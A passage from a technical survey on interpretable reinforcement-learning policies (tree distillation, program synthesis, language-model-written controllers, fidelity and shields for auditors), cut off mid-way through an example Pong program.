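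Neither DAgger nor VIPER has a built-in stopping test, so the researcher sets the number of rounds in advance and picks the best tree afterwards. DAgger's guarantee covers at least one policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last, but the version that Kohler and colleagues publish returns the last. The trees should be compared on the reward they earn in play, because the corridor example shows that selecting by fidelity can go wrong. The chosen tree then needs testing on fresh episodes, because the best validation score among 80 trees will be partly luck.

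### Recognising a bad copy

A copy may match the expert's recorded actions well and still perform badly. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Silva, Killian and colleagues fitted a tree to states and actions recorded from their best cart-pole agent, which kept the pole up for all 500 steps. With the tree, the pole fell after about 66 steps on average. Trees in general are probably not the cause, because Bastani and colleagues kept a pole up for 200 steps in a similar task with a tree that had a single test.

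Measuring fidelity on both the expert's states and the states the tree reaches helps show why a tree performs poorly. If fidelity is high on the expert's states but low on the tree's, the training data lack the states that follow a mistake, and more rounds of DAgger should help. If it is low on both, the tree may be too small or the features may leave out something the expert uses. If it is high on both and the reward is still poor, the few remaining mistakes probably fall in critical states, a problem VIPER's weights address.

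Sometimes no such repair will work, possibly because the expert's strategy is hard to write as a tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree can approximate the expert well, the resulting policy performs poorly, even though a tree that doesn't copy the expert might do the task well.

### What hardening loses

An alternative to copying a network is to train a tree by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small adjustments. An ordinary yes-or-no test does not allow this, because a tiny change to its threshold usually changes no action and so gives no hint of which way to adjust. A differentiable tree, or soft tree, replaces each test with a gradual one. Silva and colleagues use:

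```
share of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (weighted sum of features − threshold)))
```

Every state goes partly down both branches, and the output is a mixture of all the leaves. Silva and colleagues also examined which kind of training suits such trees, using a task with four states in a row and an ideal threshold of 2.5. Q-learning, which adjusts estimates of action values, had five thresholds at which the updates cancelled out, and only one of them was right. The updates in policy-gradient training, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, cancelled out only at about 2.465.

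A soft tree is difficult to read, so Silva and colleagues harden it after training. At each test they keep only the feature with the largest weight, rescale the threshold to match, and make the answer a strict yes or no. At each leaf they keep only the preferred action.

A made-up cart-pole example shows how hardening a soft test can change behaviour. Suppose the soft test is whether 0.9 × angle + 0.8 × angular velocity exceeds 0.1, with a steepness of 1. If the pole leans right by 0.15 but is already swinging back at −0.2, the weighted sum is −0.025 and the share of "yes" is 0.47. The hardened test leaves out angular velocity and checks only whether the angle exceeds 0.11, so the answer is a full "yes" even though the pole is already correcting itself.

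Marton and colleagues call the resulting drop in performance information loss. It can be small or ruinous. In the experiments by Silva and colleagues, hardening barely affected cart-pole (from 500 to 499.5), but it took a moon lander from 97.9 to −88. Copying a network into a tree can cause the same kind of loss. Marton and colleagues measured both on five control tasks, using five training runs and five test episodes per run. Their results, where higher is always better, include trees from their own method, SYMPOL, which needs no conversion:

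| Task | Network | Network copied into a tree, 5 levels | Network copied into a tree, 8 levels | Soft tree | Soft tree, hardened | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Moon lander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 95 | 97 | 96 | −4 | −10 | 94 |
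| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

Copying lost no performance on Mountain Car, but the trees were needlessly large. With eight levels, they averaged 312 nodes, although the rule "push in the direction of travel" solves the task with a single test. An algorithm that copies a network's behaviour cannot distinguish the details that affect the reward from those that don't, so it will use up the permitted nodes reproducing irrelevant ones.

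### Training the tree directly

One way to avoid losing information in conversion is to train the tree that people will read directly. An early example is *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019), which starts with a single leaf and grows the tree as the agent learns. It turns a leaf into a test only if the expected gain in reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly while the tree stays the same and returns to its starting value after each new test. On a robot navigation task, this method produced trees that had about a tenth as many nodes as those from an earlier tree-growing method and earned higher rewards.

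*Iterative Bounding MDPs* changes the task so that any optimal solution corresponds to a decision tree for the original task, then solves the new task with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Marton and colleagues object that the modified task is harder to learn and that this limits the method to very simple problems.

SYMPOL trains a tree with ordinary yes-or-no tests from the start. For each test, it stores a score for every feature and uses only the feature with the highest score. The agent always acts on strict yes-or-no answers, but the training algorithm computes its adjustments as if the answers were gradual. A separate neural network estimates how well the agent is doing during training, but nobody needs to read it because it doesn't help choose actions once training is over.

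Training is hard to keep stable because changing the test at the top of the tree can redirect every state below it. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience before each update as training goes on, ending with 128 times the initial amount. Their trees can have seven levels and up to 255 nodes, but average about 50 nodes once redundant branches are removed. The trees copied from networks averaged 60 nodes with five levels and 292 with eight.

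As the table shows, SYMPOL did at least as well as the other readable trees on cart-pole and much better on the moon lander and the pendulum. The copied trees did slightly better than SYMPOL on Mountain Car, and the larger copied tree also did slightly better on Acrobot. SYMPOL also did well in grid worlds, where features such as "lava ahead" suit yes-or-no tests. In one grid world it scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network.

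The claim that SYMPOL has no information loss is true by construction, because SYMPOL runs the same tree it trains. But this only rules out a loss from conversion, and SYMPOL still scored far below the network on the moon lander, at −57 compared with 241. Some of the loss measured for the other methods may also have causes other than conversion, since SYMPOL's own score on the moon lander fell from −9 in validation to −57 in testing without any conversion. Drops of several hundred points, as on the pendulum, are too large to explain this way.

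*SPOT* (2025) also argues for optimising a tree directly for reward instead of relying on a teacher, but notes that training trees by gradient descent does not guarantee the best possible tree.

### Distillation in 2026

Research on distillation has continued alongside direct training, and some of it addresses the weaknesses described above. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) train a shallow tree to copy an expert that balances an inverted pendulum. They collect examples from noisy runs of the expert. The noise should push the expert off its usual path and so supply some of the states that cloning lacks. They also give the tree a feature based on the physics of the task, so that it needs fewer tests. They report that the tree performs as well as the expert, but they tested it on one simple benchmark.

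Hardening is also used on rules other than trees. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains weighted rules for managing mobile phone networks. It then keeps only the highest-weighted rule for each candidate action, leaving a table of if-then rules that an operator can check line by line. A separate component called a shield can still change the action to satisfy the operator's constraints, so an auditor who reads only the table may predict the wrong action.

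*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) departs furthest from copying. It extracts rules from a trained PPO network and writes them in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It then edits the rules, keeping an edit only if it raises the total reward in evaluation. The edited rules can therefore correct the network's mistakes, but each edit that changes an action makes them a less faithful description of the network.

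## Searching for a program that performs the task

In program synthesis, someone writes a grammar that defines the permitted programs, and an algorithm searches them for one that earns a high reward. Unlike distillation, this does not require a good expert network whose behaviour fits into short rules, although an expert network can help by guiding the search.

### How fast the choices multiply

A grammar for Mountain Car can be very small:

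```
Policy    ::= Action | if Condition then Policy else Policy
Condition ::= position ≤ Number | velocity ≤ Number
Action    ::= left | nothing | right
```

The symbol "::=" means "can become", and a vertical bar separates alternatives. A derivation starts from "Policy" and replaces the capitalised words until none are left:

```
Policy
if Condition then Policy else Policy
if velocity ≤ Number then Policy else Policy
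if velocity ≤ 0 then Policy else Policy
if velocity ≤ 0 then Action else Action
if velocity ≤ 0 then left else right
```

The result is the familiar one-test rule that pushes in the direction of travel, but it is hard to find among the alternatives. If "Number" can take ten values for each feature, there are 20 possible conditions. The grammar then produces 3 programs without a test and 183 with at most one. Each further level of nesting squares the previous total, multiplies it by 20 and adds 3, which gives 669,783 programs with up to two levels of tests and about 9 trillion with up to three. At a thousand programs per second, trying them all would take about 11 minutes for two levels and about 284 years for three.

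The reward doesn't help the search much either. A car that never reaches the flag scores −200, whether its program is nearly right or hopeless. If the last word of the rule above were "left", the car would always accelerate left, never get out of the valley, and score −200, even though only one word was wrong.

### Using a network as a guide

The racing program with two engine-speed targets, described earlier, came from a method called neurally directed program search (NDPS). Verma and colleagues used two aids to make the search manageable. One is a "sketch", a narrower grammar that permits only PID controllers and if-then-else tests that switch between them. The other is an expert network, because a program's distance from the network's actions is a steadier guide than the reward. If the network accelerates by 0.8 and 0.6 in two situations and the program by 0.7 and 0.9, the distance is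 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The search works as follows:

1. Train a network to drive, then record its sensor readings and actions over one lap.
2. Generate several programs that roughly imitate those actions, race each of them, and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program and add its sensor readings to the collection, labelled with the actions the network would have taken.
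4. Turn the current program into templates by replacing its numbers with blanks and rewriting parts of it within the sketch, with priority for shorter templates.
5. Fill in the numbers that bring each template closest to the network, and keep the closest program.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 is the idea behind DAgger, but here the reward decides when the search ends, so the program does not have to match the network perfectly. Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. These are the lap times in seconds on two tracks of the racing simulator TORCS, with a limit of 12 hours for each search:

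| Policy | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Expert network | 54.3 | 109.7 |
| NDPS | 61.6 | 158.9 |
| NDPS without if-then-else | 61.6 | 165.1 |
| NDPS without the expert | 127.1 | no program finished |
| NDPS without the added states | no program finished | no program finished |
| NDPS without the sketch | no program finished | no program finished |

The programs were slower than the network, but searches without the sketch or the added states never produced a program that could finish a lap. On the easier track, the if-then-else tests saved only 0.04 seconds per lap.

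Even a short program can be misprinted in a paper. For Mountain Car, Verma and colleagues print a program that pushes left if the position is below 0.2498 and the velocity is above 0.0035, and otherwise pushes right. With the task's documented action numbers, this program pushes against the car's motion almost everywhere in the valley, and the car never reaches the flag. Yet the two versions of NDPS averaged −108 and −144 on this task, scores that are impossible unless the car sometimes reaches the flag. Reversing the velocity test gives a sensible rule, so the printed test is probably a mistake. An auditor should therefore read the file that will run, not a copy in a paper.

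In the best-known result from the TORCS experiments, the programs finished laps on four tracks that neither policy had trained on, while the networks crashed on all of them. This seemed to show that programs cope better with new situations. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with half the weight on forward speed in the reward. On the easier track, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete a lap; 10 of these also finished one unseen track and 9 finished the other. On the harder track, only 4 of 15 learned to complete a lap, but all four finished both unseen tracks. Much of the programs' advantage therefore came from cautious driving, which a different reward can also produce, although most of the cautious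 networks never learned to complete a lap of their training track.

NDPS has another weakness, which is that its expert never changes, even when no short program can imitate it. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL, which improves the network and the program in turns. It starts with a program and trains a network to add a small correction to the program's action:

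```
combined action = program's action + λ × network's correction
```

The program stays fixed during this training. Because λ is small, the combined policy remains close to behaviour that a program can express. PROPEL then searches for a new program that imitates the combined policy and repeats the cycle.

Over 25 training runs on each of five tracks, NDPS programs crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated, in 24% to 92% of runs depending on the track. PROPEL's programs crashed in 4% to 16% of runs. They were also faster, with a median lap of 94 seconds on one track compared with 108 for NDPS. However, PROPEL started from a simple hand-written controller that never crashed but took 313 seconds for the same lap. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a trained network instead, it failed on several tracks, so some of PROPEL's improvement in reliability may come from the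 hand-written controller.

PROPEL's programs also had trouble on unfamiliar tracks. They finished the test track in at least half of the runs for 10 of the 20 combinations of a training track and a different test track. The networks did so for only 2.

### Searching without an expert

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, presented LEAPS, which searches for a program using only rewards, and tested it on the grid world Karel the Robot. A small edit to a Karel program can completely change what the robot does, so LEAPS first learns a "latent space" in which programs with similar behaviour lie close together. They generated 50,000 random programs, averaging 17.9 words and symbols. They used most of these to train one network that turns a program into a list of numbers and another that turns the list back into a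 program. They trained the networks to match the original program's behaviour as well as its text, so "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" should end up near each other.

For a new task, LEAPS draws a batch of number lists, turns them into programs and runs them. It then draws the next batch from near the lists that scored best. It solved two of five tasks perfectly, climbing stairs and escaping a maze, but averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on two others. On a much larger grid of 100 by 100 cells, its programs still solved the stairs and the maze, while the networks in the original comparison failed almost completely.

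Again, the networks had been at a disadvantage. The Karel programs could test only the cells next to the robot, while one of the networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the programs' narrow view plus the robot's last action. This network scored a perfect 1.00 on four of the five tasks on the large grid, and neither it nor LEAPS could do the fifth. For an agent that has to cope with new situations, removing unnecessary inputs may matter more than writing the policy as a program.

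The learned space turned out to be unnecessary as well. *Hill climbing*, one of the simplest search methods, starts with any program, makes small edits, keeps an edit if the score rises, and stops when no edit helps. In Karel, *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) found that hill climbing on the programs themselves did significantly better than the best methods that search a latent space. The paper also found that hill climbing was less likely to get stuck in the original space than in the latent one. Latent spaces may still prove useful, but a new one now has to outperform hill climbing, which needs no training.

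In a two-player game such as MicroRTS, a program's score depends on its opponent. A search can test new programs against earlier ones, but a program tested only against the latest opponent may lose to an older one. Testing against every earlier program avoids this but wastes time on opponents that add no new information. *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (2023) presents 2L, which uses information gathered during the search to choose a helpful set of opponents. In three games, 2L was never worse than three standard ways of choosing opponents and was often far better. Its MicroRTS programs also had the highest winning rate in a simulated tournament that included the last two winners of the game's annual competition.

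### Language models that write policies

A large language model has learned from so much code that it can write a plausible Python policy from a description of the task. Researchers therefore don't need to design a small language for the policies, but they also lose the limits such a language places on the program. The search is a loop in which the model writes a program, a simulator scores it, and the model receives the program and its score with a request for a better one.

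How much the model learns about the failures appears to matter. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, had GPT-4o write policies for the simulated moon lander. They kept a population of ten programs and compared three ways of prompting the model to improve them. FunSearch shows programs in order from worse to better and asks for the next one. EoH has separate prompts for tasks such as combining two programs or changing only the numbers. EvoEngineer adds statistics from the episodes, descriptions of how landings failed, and hints about the task. An episode counted as a success if it earned at least 200 points:

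| Method | Requests to the model | Average reward | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 67 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer search | about 200 | 144 | 70% |
| PPO network | none | 214 | 60% |

EvoEngineer did best for the same number of requests, but its results varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 56 points. Its prompts differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show whether the failure reports or the hints led to its better results.

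The claim that the longer search beats PPO is weaker. Guo and colleagues report no spread for that search. They scored programs on ten episodes during the search, and if the final test was the same size, the difference between 70% and 60% is one landing. The average also suggests that the failures were severe, which would matter a lot to an auditor of a real spacecraft. If 70% of episodes earned 200 or more and the overall average was 144, the others averaged 12 or less. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their programs tend to succeed clearly or fail completely.

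#### Leaving the numbers to another algorithm

Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its numbers. In Mountain Car, "if velocity ≤ 0.05 then left else right" has the same structure as the rule that works, but the car never reaches a velocity of 0.05, so it always pushes left. The search would give this rule a bad score and might discard a structure that needed only a different number.

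In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) separate writing the program from choosing its numbers. Their software replaces each number in the language model's program with a placeholder. A second algorithm then makes random changes to the values for 100 rounds and keeps those that raise the reward. The software gives the best programs back to the language model to improve. Its database treats programs that differ only in their numbers as the same program, so the model doesn't keep working on near-copies.

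With a fairly small language model and the same running time for both methods, tuning improved the reward on all five tasks:

| Task | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62 | 181 |
| Model of the Unitree A1 robot | 34 | 153 |

The maximum score on each task is 1,000. The cheetah's score corresponds to running at 2.5 metres per second, and full reward requires 10. Bosio and colleagues compare only the two versions of their method, so the results show that tuning helps but not how well these programs would do against a neural network.

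#### Code to Control

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tests policies written by a language model on six Atari games, Flappy Bird and ten simulated robots. For the games, the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities, but no rules or demonstration. It writes a policy, then revises it after each episode based on what happened, for 20 episodes. Each revision starts from the latest version, but the software keeps a copy of the best one.

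In Pong, an early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stayed still if it was within 8 pixels. It kept arriving late and scored −8. The next revision aimed at the ball's expected height five time steps later and reduced the tolerance to 4 pixels. In simplified form, with heights measured downwards from the top of the screen, it reads:

```
target = ball height + 5 × ball's vertical velocity
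if paddle height < target − 4: move down
if paddle height > target + 4: move up
otherwise: stay
```

Suppose the paddle is at 100 and the ball is at 96, moving down by 3 per step. The old version would keep the paddle still because the difference is only 4. The new version computes a target of 111 and moves the paddle down. The new version scored +18 out of a possible 21.

Ahmed and colleagues compare their programs' scores with those of PPO networks. After 100,000 training steps, PPO scored lower in all six games. After 20 million, it scored higher in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but still lower in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps in most games, and the best Pong program took 25,312 steps and seven requests to the language model. One 20-episode run of each game took 120 requests and 487,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models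 process) in total.

The difference in steps overstates how quickly the method learns a game from nothing. A PPO network starts with random weights, while a language model was probably trained on text about Pong and may identify the game from object names such as "ball" and "player". Guo and colleagues warn that results could be worse on tasks unlike anything in the model's training data. Each Atari score is the median, over three runs, of the best single episode in each run, so the programs' average scores could well be lower.

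Most revisions did not improve on the best program so far, so, as with DAgger, the latest program is not necessarily the best. Over 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best earlier program in the same run, and 28% scored more than 25% below the episode just before. None of the programs crashed or returned an invalid action. The typical failure was a working program with worse rules, which an automatic check for errors would not catch. The best program appeared after a median of five episodes, but in some runs it came as late as the nineteenth.

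In Flappy Bird, all three of the best programs survived for the full 20,000 steps. They also all survived four of eight changes to the game without any adjustment, including stronger gravity and a narrower gap between the pipes. Refitting the numbers in the programs restored full survival in some of the other cases, but not when gravity pointed upwards, which requires different rules.

For the simulated robots, the language model, here Claude Opus 4.8, instead writes 14 features, such as the body's height or a regular rhythm, and a search algorithm finds a weight for each feature and motor. A running robot controlled this way travelled 213 metres in 1,000 steps. Some other tasks gave misleading scores because they reward the agent for every step it stays upright. The humanoid robot scored 473, higher than two methods that plan with a learned model of the task, but it ended 0.44 metres behind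 where it started. An auditor who looked only at the score would not know that the robot had failed to walk.

### What the printed programs are like to read

These programs are short compared with the trees of hundreds or thousands of nodes that distillation can produce. The counts for Code to Control leave out comments and blank lines:

| Source | Program | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Moon lander | 59 lines |
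| Bosio and colleagues | Five control tasks | under 35 lines each |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Pong | 19 lines |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Flappy Bird | about 60 lines |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Running robot | about 50 lines, plus 84 weights |

A program's length is an imperfect guide to how easy it is to follow. The Flappy Bird program contains three tests that have no effect, because the bird does nothing whether they pass or fail. The running robot's program computes 14 understandable features, but its six motor commands depend on 84 weights that are not in the printed code, so it reads more like a large linear formula than a set of rules.

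Numerical tuning can also leave tests that look meaningful but do nothing. In the program that Bosio and colleagues print for catching a ball in a cup, one test checks whether the distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the test always passes. The program's only other test always passes too. Without these tests, the program is just two formulas and is easier to understand. The tuning algorithm optimizes only the reward, so it does not penalize useless tests.

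Names and comments can mislead too, because the language model writes them along with the code. The cheetah program has a variable called "vel" that holds positions, according to the program's own description of its inputs. In the Pong program, the paddle is supposed to hold the centre position when there is no ball, according to a comment, but it stays wherever it is. The program for the four-legged robot ends by adding random noise to its actions, so a reader could follow every line correctly and still not predict the exact action.

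Guo and colleagues claim that searching for longer produced shorter code, but this is unclear because their figures conflict. They write that the length fell from 80 lines to 59, yet their table of results gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search, which would mean the program grew.

None of these three recent papers tested whether anyone but its authors could interpret the programs. Guo and colleagues counted lines of code and the separate paths through the program. They conclude that people can review, audit and certify a 59-line function, without having asked anyone to do so. Bosio and colleagues state that people can read, edit and debug their programs, and Ahmed and colleagues inspected their own programs themselves. The NDPS paper had already stated in 2018 that experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability. Experiments with people are possible, though. Trivedi and colleagues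 had people edit LEAPS programs to improve the programs' performance, and other researchers have collected human ratings of synthesized Karel and MicroRTS programs.

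## Deciding whether the rules or the network will run

A team with rules for a task often also has an expert network for it, and must decide which will control the agent. If the rules run, an auditor can read the deployed policy directly. If the network runs, the rules only describe it, and the auditor needs evidence that the description is accurate.

Rules usually perform somewhat worse than the network, and the gap depends on the task and on how short the rules have to be. The racing programs from Verma and colleagues took 13% longer per lap than the network on the easier track and 45% longer on the harder one. But rules can run faster. The Atari programs from Ahmed and colleagues chose an action in about 11 microseconds, compared with about 77 for a PPO network.

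### What 99% fidelity means

Fidelity is a simple fraction:

```
fidelity = states where the rules and the network choose the same action / states tested
```

If the network is going to run, the states should come from the network's own episodes. The rules never control the agent, so their mistakes don't compound as they would if the rules ran in the network's place. Each disagreement is a moment when an auditor using them would have predicted the wrong action.

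A fidelity of 99% sounds high, but an episode can have many steps. Over 1,000 steps:

```
expected disagreements        = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
chance of no disagreement     = 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004
```

The second line assumes that disagreements are independent. For an even chance of an episode without any, fidelity would have to be about 99.93%.

In practice, disagreements probably come in groups, because consecutive states resemble each other. If they always came in runs of ten, a 1,000-step episode would have one run on average, and the chance of an episode with no disagreements would rise to about 37%. But ten disagreements in a row can take a car off the road, even if ten isolated ones might make no difference.

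### Where the disagreements fall

An average also hides which states the rules get wrong. As in the earlier VIPER example, a small tree can match the network in 99% of states and still get every critical one wrong, because critical states are too rare to affect the average much.

VIPER's weighting reduces this risk, but only if the expert's action values are accurate. An auditor should therefore ask for a separate fidelity figure for emergencies, measured by starting episodes in dangerous situations.

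Fidelity does put a limit on how much more dangerous the network can be than the rules. From the same start and with the same random events, the two produce identical episodes until they first disagree. So if the network causes harm in an episode that the rules would have completed safely, they must have disagreed somewhere in it. This gives:

```
chance of harm with the network ≤ chance of harm with the rules + steps × (1 − fidelity)
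```

With 1,000 steps and 99% fidelity, the last term is 10, which makes the limit useless because no probability exceeds 1. Keeping the added risk to 1% would require 99.999% fidelity. To be 95% confident of that, an auditor would need to sample about 300,000 states independently and find no disagreement between the rules and the network.

A proof about the rules has the same weakness, because a single disagreement between the rules and the network can make a claim about every state false. Verma and colleagues proved that one of their steering programs changes the steering by less than 0.11 from one step to the next whenever the car's position on the track has barely changed over the last few readings. The program imitates a network that steers much more abruptly, with a standard deviation in steering of 0.60 on the easier track, compared with 0.13 for the program. These figures aren't enough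 to tell whether the network stays within the 0.11 limit. Verma and colleagues could not check the network directly, because its three layers of 600 units each made it too large for the verification tools of 2018.

The exception is an exact translation, such as the oblique trees of Orfanos and Lelis, where anything proved about the tree also holds for the network.

### Fidelity in practice

Measured fidelity can be far below 99%. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, copy an agent into a decision tree with DAgger, then have a language model explain each action from the path it takes through the tree. One of their tasks is a simulated rescue, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They measured how often the tree chose the original policy's action over 5,000 episodes with random starts:

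| Behaviour copied | Medic | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Explore every room first | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| Clear rubble and rescue victims as they turn up | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Follow a fixed route | 100% | 100% |

Fidelity was 77.9% in Pac-Man and 75.0% in BabyAI, where the agent has to find a red ball in a small grid. At 75% fidelity, if disagreements were independent, the rules and the network would match for five steps in a row only about a quarter of the time.

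Zhang and colleagues copied hand-written policies, so these figures do not show how well a tree can copy a trained network. Only the fixed route was copied perfectly, even though one might expect hand-written behaviour to be easier to copy.

Their system gives an explanation only when the tree and the original policy choose the same action. This prevents some false explanations, but it leaves an auditor with nothing to read in the states where the two differ, which make up more than a fifth of the states in Pac-Man.

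Even when the rules and the network choose the same action, their reasons can differ. In one state of the rescue task, the engineer goes east whether it is exploring or looking for rubble, and only its next move shows which. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the agent's real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That may be enough for someone working alongside a robot, but an auditor who has to rule out a harmful action needs a more faithful explanation.

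### Blocking unsafe actions

A team can also run a network and rules together. One way is to add a shield, a set of rules that checks each action before the agent takes it:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts the state that would follow and checks whether a simple backup policy could still keep the agent safe from there.
3. If it could, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

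Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 70 metres away, and the backup policy is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car then needs 40 metres to stop. If the network proposes holding that speed for one second, 50 metres will remain, so the shield allows it. If the network then proposes another second at the same speed, only 30 metres would remain, so the shield brakes instead and the car stops 10 metres short of the obstacle.

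With a shield, an auditor can establish that the agent avoids a particular harm without understanding the network. The auditor needs to check the shield, the backup policy and the prediction of what follows each action. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 67 metres to stop. It could have stopped if it had braked 70 metres away, but the shield let it continue to 50 metres, so it will crash.

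The guarantee also covers only the harm that somebody specified. The network can still drive badly within the actions that the shield allows, and reading the shield won't reveal that.

Another way to divide the work is to have a readable program select the network's inputs. In a group of moving robots, for example, a program could select the nearest robot ahead, and a network could then set a speed and direction based on that robot's position. An auditor could tell from the program which robots the network ignores, but not how the network responds to the selected robot's position.

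### Mixing rules and a network

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combine a network and rules at every step. The network receives the screen's pixels, and a set of logic rules receives a list of objects. Each gives a probability for every action. A third component, which can itself be a set of rules, sets a weight β between 0 and 1:

```
final probability = β × network's probability + (1 − β) × rules' probability
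```

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo while monkeys attack and throw coconuts. The printed rules give weight to the network when a monkey or coconut is close, and to the logic rules when nothing is around. The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules, and training adjusted their weights. Shindo and colleagues deliberately left some facts out of GPT-4o's instructions, such as that the player can punch monkeys, so the network had to learn those skills.

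On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, the mixture scored 474 in Kangaroo, 95 in Seaquest and 48 in Donkey Kong. The best of the other methods compared, which included two kinds of network and several readable policies, scored 150, 61 and 28.

An auditor can read when the network gets more weight and what the logic rules would do by themselves. But in the game Kangaroo, the network takes over when an enemy is near, so the readable rules mostly cover the safe parts of the game, and the agent's behavior in dangerous moments depends on the network, which nobody can read.

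The logic rules may not settle the action even when they have most of the weight. Suppose they give "up" a probability of 0.9 and "left" 0.1, the network gives the reverse, and the network's weight, β, is 0.2. The agent goes up with a probability of 0.74 and left with 0.26, although someone who read only the logic rules would expect 0.1 for left. The training method makes such mixtures more likely, because it penalises weights close to 0 or 1 to keep both parts in use. Shindo and colleagues note that a strict switch could replace the weighted sum, with the network acting alone whenever β is above 0.5. This would make an audit easier, since either the rules or the network would determine the action in each state.

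The balance can also change during training. In Seaquest, the agent relied mainly on its logic rules at first, then shifted towards the network as it reached stages with more enemies. An auditor would therefore want a record of β from the version that will run.

### Whether programs cope better with change

Some teams might choose to run the rules because they expect a program to generalise better to conditions that differ from those in training. A short program uses few features, so it has less opportunity to depend on accidental patterns. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of policies for grid worlds, mentions this expectation but says it needs further theoretical and empirical work.

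Several experiments seem to support it. Besides testing their programs on new tracks, Verma and colleagues made two sensors unreliable, including the engine-speed sensor that the acceleration program depends on. With a 50% chance of a blocked reading, the network crashed after 21 metres on the easier track and 71 on the harder one. The programs travelled 1,976 and 1,477 metres. In the later PROPEL experiments, they also tested decision trees, which coped with unfamiliar tracks better than the networks but worse than the programs.

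Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong. BlendRL still earned average returns of 187, 113 and 263, while a PPO network earned 0 in all three. Three facts weaken this evidence. The PPO agents had learned to shoot sharks in the normal version of Seaquest and never came up for oxygen, so they had no way to score without enemies. BlendRL also started with rules based on a description of the game, which the PPO network never received, and part of BlendRL is a neural network.

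Rajabpour and colleagues closed much of the gap with slower racing networks and Karel networks that had a narrow view. They suspect that if the programs earned as much reward as the original networks on the training tracks, they too would fail on new tracks.

They still think that programs have an advantage on some tasks, and built a maze with few walls to show it. The agent sees only the cells around it, so it must remember where it has been. A language-model search found a program that solved both the original 20-by-20 maze and one of 100 by 100, while PPO networks with a memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11 out of 1. However, the networks had not learned the small maze, so their failure on the large one is weak evidence about generalisation. The program came from a single search and uses breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that the language model had probably seen. The program also assumes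 that the agent can jump between distant cells.

Their parking experiment gives a more mixed result. A car has to leave a space between two parked cars, and the test spaces are tighter than the training ones. The programs were state machines, which switch between a few fixed manoeuvres such as "forwards and left" when a distance crosses a threshold. Rajabpour and colleagues tested every policy from 100 starting positions in each setting:

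| Result | 30 programs | 15 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Policies with no failures, training spaces | 2 | 6 |
| Policies with no failures, tighter spaces | 2 | 0 |

The programs' performance fell less when the spaces became tighter, but it was lower to begin with, and the networks still did slightly better on average. The last two rows matter more to an auditor. Six networks got out of the training spaces from all 100 starting positions, but all six failed at least once when the spaces were tighter.

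## Reading the rules to find and correct faults

The parking experiments showed which policies failed in tighter spaces, but a count of failures does not explain them. An auditor who has the rules can look for the cause, and may even notice a fault before any test exposes it. A short program for Atari Pong is good practice. It comes from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, where INTERPRETER extracted it from a trained network, and it scores 15.5 out of a possible 21. In this lightly rewritten version, "gap" stands for the height of the agent's paddle minus the height of the ball:

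```
gap = Player.y − Ball.y

when gap ≤ −0.59:
    when Ball.x ≤ −0.61: RIGHT
    otherwise, when gap ≤ −0.81: LEFT
    otherwise: NOOP
when gap > −0.59:
    when Ball.x ≤ 0.05:
        when Enemy.y ≤ 0.25: LEFT
        otherwise: RIGHT
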